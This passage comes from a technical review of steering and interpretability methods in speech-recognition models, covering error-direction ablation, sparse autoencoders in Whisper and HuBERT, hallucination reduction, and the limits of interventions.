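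Lebryk and colleagues made 22 pairs of inputs from newer parliamentary recordings. One input in each pair had a piece of benchmark audio appended, which can trigger the omission, and the other was a control. They averaged the differences between the encoder's vectors for the two inputs to get a direction. Removing this direction at a single encoder layer cut the reproduction of reference errors by 82% to 92% in Cohere Transcribe, Canary-Qwen and Parakeet. Adding it to the vectors for recordings in generic voices raised the rate only from 1–2% to 4–11% in those three models and Granite.

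The result of removing the direction is strong evidence that the behaviour in these three models depends on it. Adding the direction had a weaker effect, which suggests that it is usually not enough by itself to produce the behaviour. Two of the six models that reproduced the most errors didn't respond in the same way, so the finding doesn't apply to every recogniser with this behaviour.

The two studies also measured different outcomes. A particular copied error may have one main cause, while WER combines errors with many causes, including noise, speaking rate and difficult sentences. Even if a recogniser uses a speaker's gender or accent somewhere, adding one constant vector to every frame might not correct the resulting errors.

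### Sparse autoencoders and simple directions

A simple direction can mix several properties, because a network can represent more properties than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them. It is a small network that converts a vector h into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then reconstructs h from the list:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁)
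ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The function σ sets all but the largest values to zero. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible. Researchers call each entry of z a feature and hope that it corresponds to one recognisable property. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on every encoder layer of Whisper-small and HuBERT-Base. Each SAE represents a 768-dimensional vector with 6,144 features, about 50 of which are active at a time. Some features responded to laughter, whispering or the start of speech.

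To steer with an SAE, a researcher changes selected features and converts the result back into a vector. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin and colleagues used this to reduce false speech detections in Whisper-small. They counted these detections using the model's estimate of the probability that a clip contains no speech. Across three collections of noise and other sounds, the average false detection rate fell from 37% to 22% with a simple direction and to 12% with 100 SAE features. WER on clean LibriSpeech was 5.3% with the simple direction and 5.5% with the SAE. The two methods aren't fully comparable, because the simple direction and the SAE features came from different training recordings.

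A later study, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026), covers more data and a larger model. It tested both methods on nearly 27,000 recordings without speech and counted a hallucination whenever Whisper's built-in filter treated one as speech. The table compares interventions at the final encoder layer. Character error rate (CER) is WER computed over characters instead of words.

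| Model and method | Hallucination rate | English WER, clean LibriSpeech | Chinese CER, FLEURS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small, unchanged | 72.6% | 3.5% | 22.0% |
| Whisper-small, simple direction | 65.6% | 3.5% | 32.3% |
| Whisper-small, SAE | 14.1% | 4.5% | 79.0% |
| Whisper large-v3, unchanged | 86.9% | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Whisper large-v3, simple direction | 82.4% | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| Whisper large-v3, SAE | 29.0% | 2.4% | 42.9% |

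The SAE reduced hallucinations far more than the simple direction did in both models. It also harmed English transcription less in large-v3 but more in Whisper-small. The simple direction was better for Chinese, and the SAE made Chinese transcripts nearly useless in Whisper-small. Some of the damage to Chinese transcripts comes from imperfect reconstruction. Passing large-v3's vectors through an SAE without changing any features roughly doubled the CER on average across layers, probably because the SAEs hadn't been trained on Chinese speech.

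The SAE had little or no advantage in detecting hallucinations. The researchers trained linear classifiers to predict which recordings would cause hallucinations and measured performance by AUC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over layers, classifiers trained on the original vectors scored 0.76 in Whisper-small and 0.77 in large-v3, and those trained on SAE features scored 0.74 and 0.80. The two methods had similar probe scores but differed greatly in how well they changed the output.

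Calm-Whisper, an earlier alternative to SAEs and simple directions, silences a few attention heads in large-v3's decoder. On a collection of city sounds, it cut the hallucination rate from 96.0% to 24.1%, compared with 30.7% for the SAE and 90.2% for the simple direction. However, it raised English WER to 3.6%, versus 2.4% for the SAE. In the hallucination study, Aparin and colleagues take the SAE's success as a sign that hallucination is already detectable in the encoder's vectors, but Calm-Whisper's result shows that changing the decoder can also reduce it.

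For prosody, Peng and Nuchged found that changing 33 to 102 SAE features, instead of a full direction, was enough to push the answer towards the chosen category in 17 of 18 combinations. As with simple directions, this showed that the intervention could control the answer, but not that the model recognised prosody better.

### Unnatural vectors and duplicate information

A strong intervention can change the intended score by breaking the model. When *AudioSAE* tripled the strength of its SAE steering, false speech detections fell to between 0% and 3%, but WER on real speech rose to 98.4%. In the hallucination study, steering layer 1 of Whisper-small cut hallucinations to 0.9% but raised English WER to 124%. WER can exceed 100% because it counts inserted words. Steering this strong may produce activations that never arise from a real recording, so the model's response to them is weak evidence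 of how it normally works.

Swaps use activations from real recordings, but they can still create an unnatural combination if the inserted activation conflicts with the rest of the recording. Changing the audio itself avoids this problem. Lebryk and colleagues found that appending ordinary conversation to a benchmark clip sharply reduced copying of reference errors in five models. This supports the result they got by removing a direction, although it doesn't show which part of the network is responsible.

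Barez and colleagues warn that a direction found with one set of inputs may not work on another, and that steering can change several features at once or act through an unintended route. They treat successful steering as evidence that a direction influences the output, not as an explanation of how the model produces it. Steering with random directions of the same length or with directions from shuffled labels, and testing on unrelated tasks, would help show whether an effect is specific to the property.

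An intervention with no effect is also hard to interpret, because a model may store the same information more than once. Suppose two numbers in a vector both equal 1 when a voice is angry, and the next layer uses whichever is larger. Erasing only one of them doesn't change the output, but erasing both does.

*AudioSAE* contains evidence of this kind of redundancy. In tests with five accents, a classifier could identify the accent from a small fraction of the SAE's features, but Aparin and colleagues had to remove about 2,000 of the 6,144 features to eliminate the accent information. Removing 1,152 features erased almost all information about the spoken letter A, while the classifier could still recognise the other vowels. An experiment that removed only the ten most informative accent features might therefore find no change in the output even if the model relied on accent.

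In a transformer, the information may also survive in other frames and return to the erased position at the next layer. Researchers who find no effect should train new probes on the layers above the erasure to check that the property is still missing there.
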